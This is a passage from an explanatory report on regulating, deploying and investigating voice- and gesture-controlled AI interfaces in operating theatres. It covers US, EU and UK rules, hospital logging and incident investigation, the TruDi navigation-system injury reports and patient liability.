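| Cybersecurity and change-plan provisions | Law | Binding where they apply |
| Software documentation (2023) | Final guidance | Follow it or justify another method |
| Human factors information (May 2026) | Final guidance | Follow it or justify another method |
| Change plans for AI-enabled software | Final guidance | Follow it or justify another method |
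| AI device life cycle (January 2025) | Draft | Useful for planning, may change |
| Robotically assisted surgical devices (September 2026) | Draft | Useful for planning, may change |
| Generative AI devices (August 2026) | Discussion paper | No compliance expected |

### The 2026 draft on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before selling them. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) says it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) lists topics including system stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, labelling and training.

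The draft covers teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It would therefore cover voice commands that move such a robot's instruments or camera, as part of the robotic system. It would not cover a voice-controlled lamp, viewer or standalone operating table, because these are not surgical robots. None of the topics Kelly lists is specific to voice, gesture or gaze, so a manufacturer adding one of these to a robot would have to work out how the general recommendations apply.

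In a conventional surgical robot, latency is the delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the instrument's movement, and the surgeon corrects the motion continuously by watching the screen. Davila and colleagues measured a delay of about 1.7 seconds for spoken commands, which makes continuous correction impossible. The submission should therefore report the voice delay separately and explain how far the instrument can travel before the surgeon can stop it. The training recommendations could also cover what a surgeon should do when the robot carries out the wrong command.

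The draft excludes autonomous systems, so a voice-controlled camera that also follows the instruments by itself may fall outside its scope. It also excludes systems with the surgeon's console outside the operating room. Medmarc notes that the FDA considers some of the draft's recommendations relevant to these excluded systems.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices, align the draft with other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. Taylor reports that the agency wants to finalise the document quickly.

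On 2 and 3 December, the FDA held a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities, covering terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous* reports that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems and that advances in several fields have sped up the development of their autonomous capabilities. The subject matters for hands-free interfaces because regulators writing future rules will have to decide when interpreting a surgeon's request becomes choosing an action for the surgeon, although the workshop itself does not create new requirements.

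### The EU Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is binding law. Before selling a device, a manufacturer must manage its risks, evaluate clinical evidence, prepare technical documentation and run a quality system. For Class IIa, IIb and III devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks this work. The manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device declares compliance without this check. A device that complies carries the CE mark.

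Several of the MDR's safety requirements are especially relevant to hands-free interfaces. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account the users' training and the environment. If they intend a device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connection. Software must be repeatable and reliable in line with its intended use. Zhou's prototype would have difficulty meeting that last requirement if it controlled a table, because its output varies.

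Under the MDR's classification rules, software that drives another device is in the same class as that device. Operating tables are usually Class I, so software that drives only a table usually would be too. High-frequency surgical generators, which cut tissue with electric current, are Class IIb. If the interface could also switch on a generator, the stricter rule would apply and a notified body would have to assess it. Leaving out the generator makes the product safer and easier to sell, but then nobody independent has to check the speech software that moves the table.

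The class of an image viewer that doesn't drive another device depends on what its information is for. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause death or serious deterioration in health. Software that only stores or transmits images is generally not a medical device. A documentation assistant that only records dictation would also usually fall outside the MDR, but one that extracts findings to guide treatment could be covered.

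Article 22 of the MDR also covers companies that combine CE-marked devices from several manufacturers into one system. They must verify that the devices are compatible and declare that they have done so. If the combination does not fit the devices' original intended purposes, the company must treat it as a new device. This rule would apply to a contractor who connects a general-purpose voice assistant to an operating table whose instructions allow only the manufacturer's own remote. Hospitals can build devices for their own use under Article 5(5), but they must still meet the safety requirements, document the design and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

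### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the MDR requires a notified body to assess that device. A voice controller for a surgical generator could therefore be high-risk, while one that moves only a Class I table would not be, because the table's manufacturer certifies it without a notified body.

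For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires risk management throughout the product's life. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically so that people can trace how it worked. For a voice interface, those records should include rejected commands as well as completed ones. Under Article 15, the manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make it resistant to errors, faults and attacks. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy for voice commands, so the manufacturer has to choose the measure and justify it.

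Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that AI systems be designed so people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. On an insufflator, the stop control should block new voice commands without shutting off the gas.

Article 26 requires deployers, in this case hospitals, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If hospitals have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that lets its supplier delete recordings after a month needs to check that the event logs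 are not deleted too.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give technical information to companies that build on those models, with an exemption for some open-source models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose. The maker of an interface may therefore receive documentation for its language model but not for its speech recogniser.

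As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer that is ready by 2 August 2027 will be on time in either case, but one that plans for 2028 should first confirm the date in the EU's Official Journal. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the MDR to another part of the Act's list of product laws. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, though the Commission could bring them in later through rules made under the MDR.

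### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Manufacturers can use the British UKCA mark, and Great Britain also accepts many CE-marked devices under transitional arrangements, which the MHRA has proposed to make indefinite. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Under both British and EU rules, software that drives a device takes that device's class.

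The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the MHRA regulates medical AI mainly through device law. It runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test ways of assessing AI devices. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. They apply to all classes, including Class I, so they would cover a voice-controlled table.

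Britain and the United States treat documentation assistants differently. NHS England's 2025 guidance on "ambient scribing", software that listens to consultations and drafts notes, says that products using generative AI to summarise are likely to be medical devices. Plain transcription that the user can easily check is less likely to count. If a supplier upgrades its dictation tool to summarise operations, a hospital in England should therefore ask whether the supplier has registered the new version with the MHRA.

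The NHS in England also has two mandatory clinical-safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both require a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. They also require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, to oversee the work. A manufacturer cannot complete the hospital's part. For example, the manufacturer's safety case might assume that the surgeon can always reach a stop control, and the hospital has to check whether that is true in each theatre.

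The standards define a health IT system as a product that provides electronic information for health or social care. An image viewer and a documentation assistant fit that definition, but a controller that only moves a table fits it less clearly. Of the three, the controller could most easily injure the patient, so a cautious hospital would apply DCB0160 to it even though it may fall outside the definition.

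### What technical standards add

IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, describes how to identify the tasks in which a use error could cause harm, improve the design through early tests with users, and evaluate the finished interface. It covers mistakes in normal use but does not require the manufacturer to control abnormal use, such as deliberately taping down the pedal that lets the table move. The manufacturer still has to consider foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard.

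The IEC 60601 series covers medical electrical equipment. Its general standard requires equipment to stay safe when a single component fails. IEC 60601-1-2 covers electromagnetic interference, which is relevant to the Maquet table recall described earlier. Other standards in the series cover operating tables, surgical lights and high-frequency surgical equipment. Electrical tests would not catch an interface that moves the table when a surgeon asks for less light. For software, many manufacturers use IEC 62304, which sets out how to develop and maintain medical device software.

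These standards are legally voluntary, but regulators encourage companies to use them. The FDA recognises many standards, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with them in its submission. In the EU, a device that follows a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, but only if the Official Journal lists that standard under the MDR. The United Kingdom has a similar system of designated standards. However, the NHS in England treats DCB0129 and DCB0160 as mandatory.

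### Requirements side by side

The table lists the main requirements for manufacturers, and for hospitals under regimes that give them duties. Hospitals also contribute to incident reporting, which the next section describes.

| Regime | Validation | Human oversight | Updates | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law and FDA guidance | Evidence depends on class and route; user testing where risk warrants it | No general duty to name an overseer; covered through design, instructions and training | New submission for significant changes unless an authorised plan covers them; exempt devices must stay within the exemption | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days |
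| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evaluation and proof of safety and performance; notified body above ordinary Class I | Reduce use error through design and information; no named overseer | Notified body assesses substantial changes above ordinary Class I | Serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Test against chosen accuracy and risk measures; state accuracy in the instructions | Manufacturer designs for it; hospital assigns competent people | New assessment for substantial modifications, but not for changes already assessed in advance | For medical devices, mainly breaches of fundamental rights; safety incidents go through the MDR |
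| UK device regulations | Evidence depends on class; outside assessment above ordinary Class I | Covered through design and instructions | Outside body reviews significant changes where it assessed the device | Serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 in England | Hazard log and clinical safety case from both manufacturer and hospital | Clinical safety officer oversees the safety process, not each command | Both reassess the risk and update the safety case | Both record and manage safety incidents |

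### Do the rules duplicate each other or leave gaps?

Manufacturers have a good case that some of the work overlaps, and describing the same safeguard in several formats does not help patients. Both the MDR and the AI Act require a company selling a voice-controlled surgical robot in the EU to manage risk, write technical documentation, control cybersecurity and monitor the product. The groups that want the FDA to align its draft guidance on robots with other guidance have a similar complaint.

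The AI Act already removes part of this burden. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and have the notified body check compliance with both laws in a single assessment, and most safety incidents go through the MDR's reporting system. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would reduce the burden further, but it could also remove duties that the MDR does not contain, such as the hospital's duty to assign trained people with authority over the system. If that duty disappears for medical devices, someone should explain who will ensure that the person expected to stop an operating table can reach the control.

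SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, says that device classes suited equipment with fixed functions but fit poorly with products that combine hardware and AI. For example, regulators placed operating tables in a low-risk class when a person moved them by pressing a labelled button. Software that interprets speech can now be added under that same class without anyone reassessing it.

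Class I devices are still subject to safety duties, and a regulator can act against a dangerous device of any class. Requiring outside review of every voice-controlled lamp would slow down useful products and take reviewers' time from more dangerous ones. But action after an injury comes too late for the first patient, and an inspector who looks at the quality system may never test the spoken command that makes the system confuse the lamp with the table.

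Each complaint is therefore justified, but for a different product. A surgical robot already undergoes detailed review, so regulators could merge some of its paperwork with little loss of safety. They could classify a table controller by the worst movement a misunderstood command can cause, and require outside review unless an independent safeguard, such as a pedal that cuts power to the motor, prevents that movement. Until they do, a manufacturer can publish its safety case, and a hospital can refuse to buy a Class I voice controller without one.

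## Introducing the interface in a hospital and investigating incidents

A hospital that accepts a manufacturer's safety case still has to check that the conditions in it hold locally. The invented case for a voice-controlled table, for example, assumed noise of up to 65 decibels and a pedal that someone holds down. An orthopaedic theatre where surgeons use power tools may be louder, and an older table may have no pedal.

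### Checks before the first operation

The hospital first compares the manufacturer's intended use with what its surgeons plan to do, including the equipment they want to connect. If the product is intended only for viewing images and the surgeons also want to control the operating table with it, the safety evidence doesn't cover their plan. The hospital should then drop the plan or ask for more evidence.

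Staff then test the interface in each theatre where they will use it. They can't repeat the manufacturer's large trials, but they can find problems that depend on the room. They measure the noise during a normal day's surgery. Each team member gives commands from their usual position, wearing a mask, with the suction running. Someone also gives commands in the theatre next door, to check that nothing moves in this one. Finally, the team tries every manual control with the interface switched off, and whoever will oversee the table practises reaching the stop control with the sterile drapes in place.

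Hospitals also need a record of which versions of each product they use together. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) describes a recall of 1,198 adapters for TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. The system might not meet its accuracy specification when surgeons used certain revisions of the adapter with certain revisions of the patient tracker. A hospital that checked each part separately could have missed the problem. A voice interface could develop a similar fault after the hospital replaces a microphone or updates the operating table's software.

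### First users, an owner and suspension limits

A cautious hospital begins with image viewing, in one theatre, with a few trained surgeons. It adds lamp control after the team has used the viewer for some months, and considers table control last. Problems with new AI products often appear early. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) cites a research letter that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. If other hospitals adopt the riskier functions first, a hospital that waits a year before using them can learn from those hospitals' problems.

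One named person should be responsible for the interface. This person keeps the list of approved users and functions, reviews errors, and can suspend a function without asking the surgeons who use it. A deputy needs the same authority at night and at weekends. In England, the clinical safety officer could take this role. The surgeon who campaigned to buy the product is a poor choice, because suspending it would mean admitting that the purchase had gone badly.

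The owner also needs suspension limits that the hospital has set in advance. Any unrequested movement of a table or camera arm should lead to immediate suspension of that function. For less harmful errors, staff should keep a count and suspend use when it reaches a set limit. Suppose the safety case allows one wrong display per 100 commands, and staff review 200 commands a week. They should expect an average of two errors a week, with more in some weeks by chance. If six errors in a week trigger suspension, an interface that meets its target has about a 2% chance of being suspended in any week, or slightly less than one false alarm a year. If the true error rate has risen to 4%, the weekly chance of suspension is about 80%.

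People have to count the wrong displays, because the software can't identify them. The owner can look in the log for warning signs, such as commands that the surgeon repeated or reversed within a few seconds, and ask the surgeon about them.

The hospital should also refuse automatic updates. When a new version arrives, the owner tries it in one theatre, using the before-and-after comparison described earlier, and keeps the old version ready to restore. A cloud supplier may not allow this, so the hospital has to settle it in the contract.

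### The Stockport pilot

In August 2026, National Health Executive's *Trust pioneers voice recognition technology to enhance surgical patient safety* reported that Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, in north-west England, had become the first NHS trust to pilot voice recognition in surgery. The system, Voice-Care, takes teams through the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which staff complete before, during and at the end of an operation. It prompts them by voice and records their spoken answers. None of its announced functions operates surgical equipment, so the pilot can't provide evidence about voice control of devices.

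Better use of the checklist could still help patients. Shi and colleagues cite a large trial in which complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals adopted the checklist. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust says Voice-Care ensures "100% compliance" with the checklist standards, but its announcement gives no results to support this prediction and doesn't name the measures it will use to judge the pilot. In a customer testimonial reported by Williams in *Voice-Care in the Operating Theatre*, the company makes the same claim about an earlier version for inserting lines into veins, a procedure of about 40 steps.

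Recorded compliance is a weak measure of whether the team did the checks. Software can keep a checklist open until every item has an answer, which would produce a perfect record even if nobody had looked at the patient's wristband. A recogniser that falsely detects a "yes" during a pause could record a check that never happened. An observer would have to compare what the team did with what the system recorded.

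The pilot's ultimate aim is to reduce "never events", serious errors that hospitals should always be able to prevent, such as operating on the wrong site. These events are too rare to show whether the pilot is working. Shi and colleagues cite American estimates of between 0.09 and 4.5 wrong-site or wrong-procedure events per 10,000 cases. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would expect between one every 11 years and four or five a year. It could judge the pilot much sooner by the share of checks that observers see the team perform properly.

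Voice-Care plans to install the system in all 17 theatres at Stockport NHS Foundation Trust, according to Williams in *Voice-Care To Deploy Award-Winning Surgical Workflow Solution into Stockport NHS Foundation Trust*. If all 17 start together, the trust will be able to compare results only with those from before the installation. Starting a few theatres at a time would let it compare theatres using the system with theatres still using the old method over the same months.

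### What a log must contain

After an incident, investigators have to trace the command from the surgeon's voice to the movement of the operating table. The table below shows what they would need for the invented incident in which a surgeon says "light down" and the operating table lowers. The figures are made up.

| Log entry | Example | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or sensor input, starting before activation | "Light down", with suction noise over the first word | What the surgeon said |
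| Original transcript | "Down" | Whether the recogniser lost a word |
| Interpretation, with the context the model used | "Table down"; the previous command concerned the table | Whether the language model chose the device |
| Confidence | 62% for the table, 31% for the lamp | Whether a higher threshold would have blocked the command |
| Software versions and settings | Version 4.2, randomness set to zero | Whether they can repeat the error |
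| Device state | Table level, camera arm attached | Whether moving the table was dangerous |
| Action sent and action received | Lower by 5 centimetres, in both records | Whether the network changed or delayed the command |
| Feedback | "Lowering the table", one second after it moved | Whether the team had a useful warning |
| Override | Nurse pressed stop after three seconds | Whether human oversight worked |

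Several of these entries are easy to leave out. If the log keeps only the corrected transcript, such as "table down", investigators can't tell whether an error came from the surgeon, the recogniser or the language model. Without the device's state, a command that endangered the patient may look normal. Rejected commands also matter, because a surgeon may have said "stop" twice before anyone reached the button.

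The clocks in the interface and the devices it controls also have to agree. Suppose the operating table's clock is three seconds behind the interface's. If the interface sends a command at 10:42:12 and the table starts moving half a second later, the table's log will record the movement at 10:42:09.5. The table then appears to have moved before the command, and investigators may wrongly blame someone with a remote control. Connecting every device to the same time server prevents most such errors. Staff can check the clocks by giving one test command each morning and comparing the times in the two logs.

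Even a complete log can't show what the surgeon wanted. A button for marking an error as soon as it happens would help, because people may not remember a minor command reliably by the end of a long operation.

### Recordings and privacy

The most useful evidence for investigating an incident is often the most intrusive. A microphone used to detect a wake word can also pick up a patient's diagnosis, an argument between colleagues or a nurse's phone call about a sick child.

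Cambridge University Hospitals tells outpatients that its appointment transcription system may store audio for up to seven days and transcripts for up to 30. These periods may suit note-taking, where a clinician checks the notes soon afterwards, but they would be short for a system that moves equipment, because some surgical injuries appear only after the patient goes home. If a patient returned on the tenth day, the transcript might read "down", and investigators would have no recording to check whether the surgeon had also said "light". After 30 days they would have neither. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't solve this, because the Act does not specify that logs must include raw audio.

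One compromise is to keep only short clips around each command. With 30 commands of 15 seconds each, the clips would total seven and a half minutes, about 4% of a three-hour operation. However, the system won't save a clip if it misses its wake word, so the hospital would lose the evidence of ignored commands. Another option is to record the whole operation, store the recording inside the hospital and delete it after a fixed period unless someone locks it. This gives investigators more evidence but protects privacy less. Clips are probably enough for an image viewer, but the case is stronger for an operating table to have a full recording that the hospital keeps for at least as long as injuries usually take to appear.

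Protecting privacy in camera recordings can also remove evidence that investigators need. A gesture system can save the outline of a hand instead of video, which makes people harder to identify. But if the system followed an assistant's hand instead of the surgeon's, investigators may not be able to tell from the outline alone.

The hospital should tell patients about recording before surgery, since they can't object under general anaesthetic. If a patient refuses, the team needs to be able to operate without the interface. Staff may not feel free to refuse their employer, so a written rule can protect them better than a consent form. It should state who may listen to recordings and for what purpose, and bar their use in routine performance reviews. Without such a rule, staff may speak less openly during surgery, including about safety. The hospital can't promise complete secrecy, though,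 because a court may order it to hand over recordings after a patient is injured.

### From the incident to the report

When a device does something unexpected, the team first stops any movement, checks the patient and follows the shutdown steps it practised in drills. The surgeon then decides whether to continue under manual control. Afterwards, someone tells the patient or family what happened and what the hospital does not yet know.

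Next, the hospital preserves the evidence, ideally before anyone restarts the equipment, because restarting can erase temporary records. The owner locks the logs and recordings, stops any automatic deletion or update, and asks cloud suppliers to keep their records and the exact model version. Staff photograph the position of the table, pedals and microphone, then take the equipment out of use. Each person writes an account before discussing the event with the others, because a confident colleague can change what someone remembers.

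Investigators can then follow the command through the log and look for the first point at which two records disagree.

| First disagreement | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|
| Between what the surgeon meant and what the surgeon said | Use error |
| Between the audio and the transcript | Recognition error |
| Between the transcript and the interpretation | Interpretation error |
| Between the interpretation and the command the table received | Software or network fault |
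| Between the command and the movement | Table fault, or another person using a control |

In the invented incident, the recogniser made the first error when it transcribed "light down" as "down". The language model then supplied the wrong device, and nothing blocked the movement while the camera arm was attached. If investigators stopped at the recogniser, they would recommend a better microphone and leave the other two weaknesses in place.

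An investigation can also end too early by settling on "use error" as the cause. Reuters describes 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the incidents to "user confusion" and some to the way the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain each incident fully. Access to the underlying data can thus greatly reduce the number of failures attributed to a device. But the review leaves open why users were confused, which a hospital would want to know because a confusing display is a design problem.

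Investigators then test other explanations, starting with the ones they find least likely. No patient should be on the table during these tests. They play the recording through the same software version, with the same previous commands, and see whether the table moves. If the model's output varies, they have to repeat this many times. They try again with the voice interface disconnected. If the table still moves, the cause may be a wet pedal, a faulty remote or electrical interference. Changing one component at a time takes longer than changing several at once, but it lets investigators identify which change mattered.

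Finally, the hospital reports the incident. It should contact the manufacturer before finishing the investigation, because other hospitals may be running the same software version. If a device may have caused a death or serious injury, an American hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days, and must also report deaths to the FDA within that time. In the United Kingdom, staff can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. A useful report includes the software version, the connected equipment, the words spoken and the movement that followed, and separates these facts from opinions about the cause.

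### What the TruDi reports can prove

TruDi is a navigation aid, not a hands-free interface, and surgeons don't give it commands to move anything. Its history is relevant because it includes a well-documented dispute over whether AI in an operating room injured patients.

The FDA cleared the original system in March 2018, according to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* (2018). In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added two AI software features, which Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* names as TruSeg and TruPath. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

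Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it. The later reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of these ten cases allegedly involved TruDi showing an instrument in the wrong place.

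Reports involving TruDi rose from fewer than three a year (eight in about three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly a ninefold increase. This doesn't show that the rate of injury rose, because if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it warns that reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own.

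Other faults could have caused some of the errors. On 12 November 2021, weeks after it promoted the AI features, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 TruDi suction instruments that it had calibrated incorrectly, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* (2021). Because the AI launch and this recall were so close together, a change in reports after the launch could also be related to the recall. In September 2023 the company began recalling TruDi systems that ran a particular software version with certain curettes (scraping instruments). The screen could show the curette's tip in the wrong place, and AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0127-2024* (2023) lists fluid leaks and damage to the base of the skull among the possible harms. These harms match injuries in the reports, but the stated reason for the recall does not mention AI. The fault behind the 2025 adapter recall is a third possible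 source of position errors.

Such errors were also known before AI was added to the product. FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) warned surgeons about inaccurate positions in this class of device. TruDi finds instruments by electromagnetic tracking, whereas its AI features label anatomy and plan routes. Investigators would therefore need to know whether the screen showed the instrument in the wrong place, which would suggest a tracking or calibration problem, or showed it in the correct position on wrongly labelled anatomy, which would suggest a problem with the AI.

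According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared one version of TruDi without clinical data. In bench tests, its average position error was 0.55 millimetres, well within the 2-millimetre specification. Those tests show that the tracking can be accurate, but not whether it was accurate in a particular patient, whose tracker may have slipped.

The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph (surgery in June 2022) and Donna Fernihough (May 2023), have each sued in Texas. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies both sets of allegations, and its owner since 2024, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. Integra is right that the FDA reports don't establish a causal connection, but the reports can't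 rule one out either, so the lack of proof isn't evidence that the AI was safe.

The same surgeon performed both operations, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the device from that of the surgeon's technique. Reuters also found that Acclarent had paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024. These payments illustrate why a hospital should choose investigators with no financial ties to the manufacturer, though they don't show that anyone did anything wrong.

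Ralph's efforts to find the cause show how hard it can be for a patient to get technical evidence. eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (2024) recounts that, before suing Acclarent, she asked a court to let her question the company to find out whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the device was responsible. She also sought the name of the AI supplier. Acclarent offered to name the supplier in a sworn statement, but Ralph declined and pursued fuller questioning (Bishop, *AI Litigation Update*). The trial court granted her request, but on 7 June 2024 an appeals court ordered it to reverse that decision (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). The ruling concerned whether she had justified questioning the company before a lawsuit, and did not address whether the AI was defective. Both lawsuits were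 still under way when Reuters published its report in February 2026.

Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Before signing a contract for a voice interface, a hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking for the name of every AI supplier and a right to the logs after an incident.

### Searching for hands-free incidents

The FDA publishes adverse-event reports and recalls in searchable databases, but those involving hands-free interfaces are hard to find. The databases group reports by type of device, so a report about a voice-controlled table would probably appear among those for ordinary tables. The Maquet and Meera recalls described earlier both concern table controls, but neither involves voice. A search for "voice" can also return devices that only speak to their users, and a search for "pedal" can return many kinds of surgical equipment.

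The wording of the reports causes a bigger problem. A nurse who sees a table move may write that it "moved by itself", without knowing that the interface had misheard a request for less light. Someone searching for voice-control errors would miss that report. Even for products known to use AI, the cause is often unclear. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, of which at least 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other incidents may have had different causes, or the people who reported them may not have known that software was involved.

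A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an interface is safe. A buyer can learn more by asking the manufacturer for all complaints about unintended actions and the number of operations in which hospitals have used the product. Hospitals can help each other by writing "voice control" or "gesture control" in their own reports whenever such an interface was active, even if they don't think it caused the problem.

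## Deciding who answers for harm

An investigation can show that the speech recogniser missed a word and the language model then selected the wrong device, but this doesn't settle who should apologise, who should stop practising or who should pay the patient. Different bodies decide those questions under different rules, and they can reach different answers about the same event.

### Four kinds of responsibility

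| Kind | Question | Who decides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Did someone act badly, given what they knew and could control? | The patient, colleagues and the person involved | Apology, loss of trust |
| Professional | Is this clinician fit to practise? | A medical or nursing board | Retraining, restrictions, loss of licence |
| Regulatory | Did a company or hospital break a rule? | Agencies such as the FDA and MHRA, or a criminal court | Recall, fine, prosecution |
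| Compensation | Who must pay for the injury? | A court, an insurer or a compensation scheme | Money for the patient |

In the invented incident, a surgeon says "light down" and the operating table lowers. The surgeon did nothing wrong, so a medical board would have no reason to act. The patient might still win compensation from the manufacturer, in some cases without showing that anyone was careless. A regulator can also fine a company when nobody has been hurt. A large company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but patients receive none of that money.

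### What the patient has to prove

Most patients who sue after surgery allege negligence, meaning that someone injured them by failing to take reasonable care. Courts compare a surgeon with a reasonably competent surgeon in the same position. A surgeon who moves the table by voice while a camera arm is attached, despite training that warned against it, could fall below that standard. Asking for less light while the suction is running would not fall below it, unless the team knew that suction interfered with the system's speech recognition.

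A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, and it can also be liable for failing in its own duties, such as maintaining equipment and deciding which surgeons may use it. Those duties matter more in the United States, where many surgeons are not hospital employees.

The patient can also claim that the product had a manufacturing defect, a design defect or an inadequate warning. A manufacturing defect affects only units that differ from the design, such as one with a cracked microphone, while a design defect affects every unit. A language model that turns "down" into "table down" is usually working as its developers built it, so the patient would normally allege a design defect. In many American states, this means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, such as a pedal that someone must hold down. The manufacturer's own safety case could help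 either side, because it should record whether the company considered a pedal and why it rejected one.

Whichever claim the patient brings, they normally have to prove that the fault or defect more likely than not caused the injury. Torn tissue around a port can have other causes, such as how the surgeon inserted it. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has such a tear when the table stays still, and 3 in 100 when it drops with the arm attached. If a patient has a tear after a drop, the chance that the drop caused it is about two in three, which is enough to meet that standard. If only 1.5 in 100 patients had a tear after a drop, the chance would be one in three, and the patient could lose even though the drop had raised the risk by half. Reliable figures are unlikely to exist, so experts would mostly argue about the video, the timing and the wound.

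An anaesthetised patient also has the problem of having seen nothing. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. California's highest court let the claim go ahead against everyone who had been in charge of the patient or the equipment and expected them to explain what had happened, though not every court would do the same.

### United States: when federal law blocks a claim

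Federal law can stop a claim against a manufacturer before a court hears the evidence, which lawyers call pre-emption. Since 1976, it has barred states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that differ from federal ones or add to them, and a jury's verdict can count as a state requirement.

How far US federal law blocks patients' state-law claims against a device manufacturer depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) process as equivalent to an older device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court blocked claims over a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, because the FDA had fully reviewed its safety and effectiveness before approving it. A patient can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke a federal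 requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

Pre-emption would rarely protect a company that added voice control to an operating table or the da Vinci SP robot, because operating tables are exempt from FDA review and the robot went through the 510(k) process. The *Riegel* majority's argument that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients who benefited from the same design has little force for a voice-controlled table, because no FDA reviewer has weighed the table's benefits against its risks.

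### United States: whom the manufacturer must warn

Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is expected to judge what the patient needs to know. The rule suits prescription drugs better than voice interfaces, because a warning that suction noise may hide the first word of a command, for example, is useful to the nurse standing by the stop button but not to the patient.

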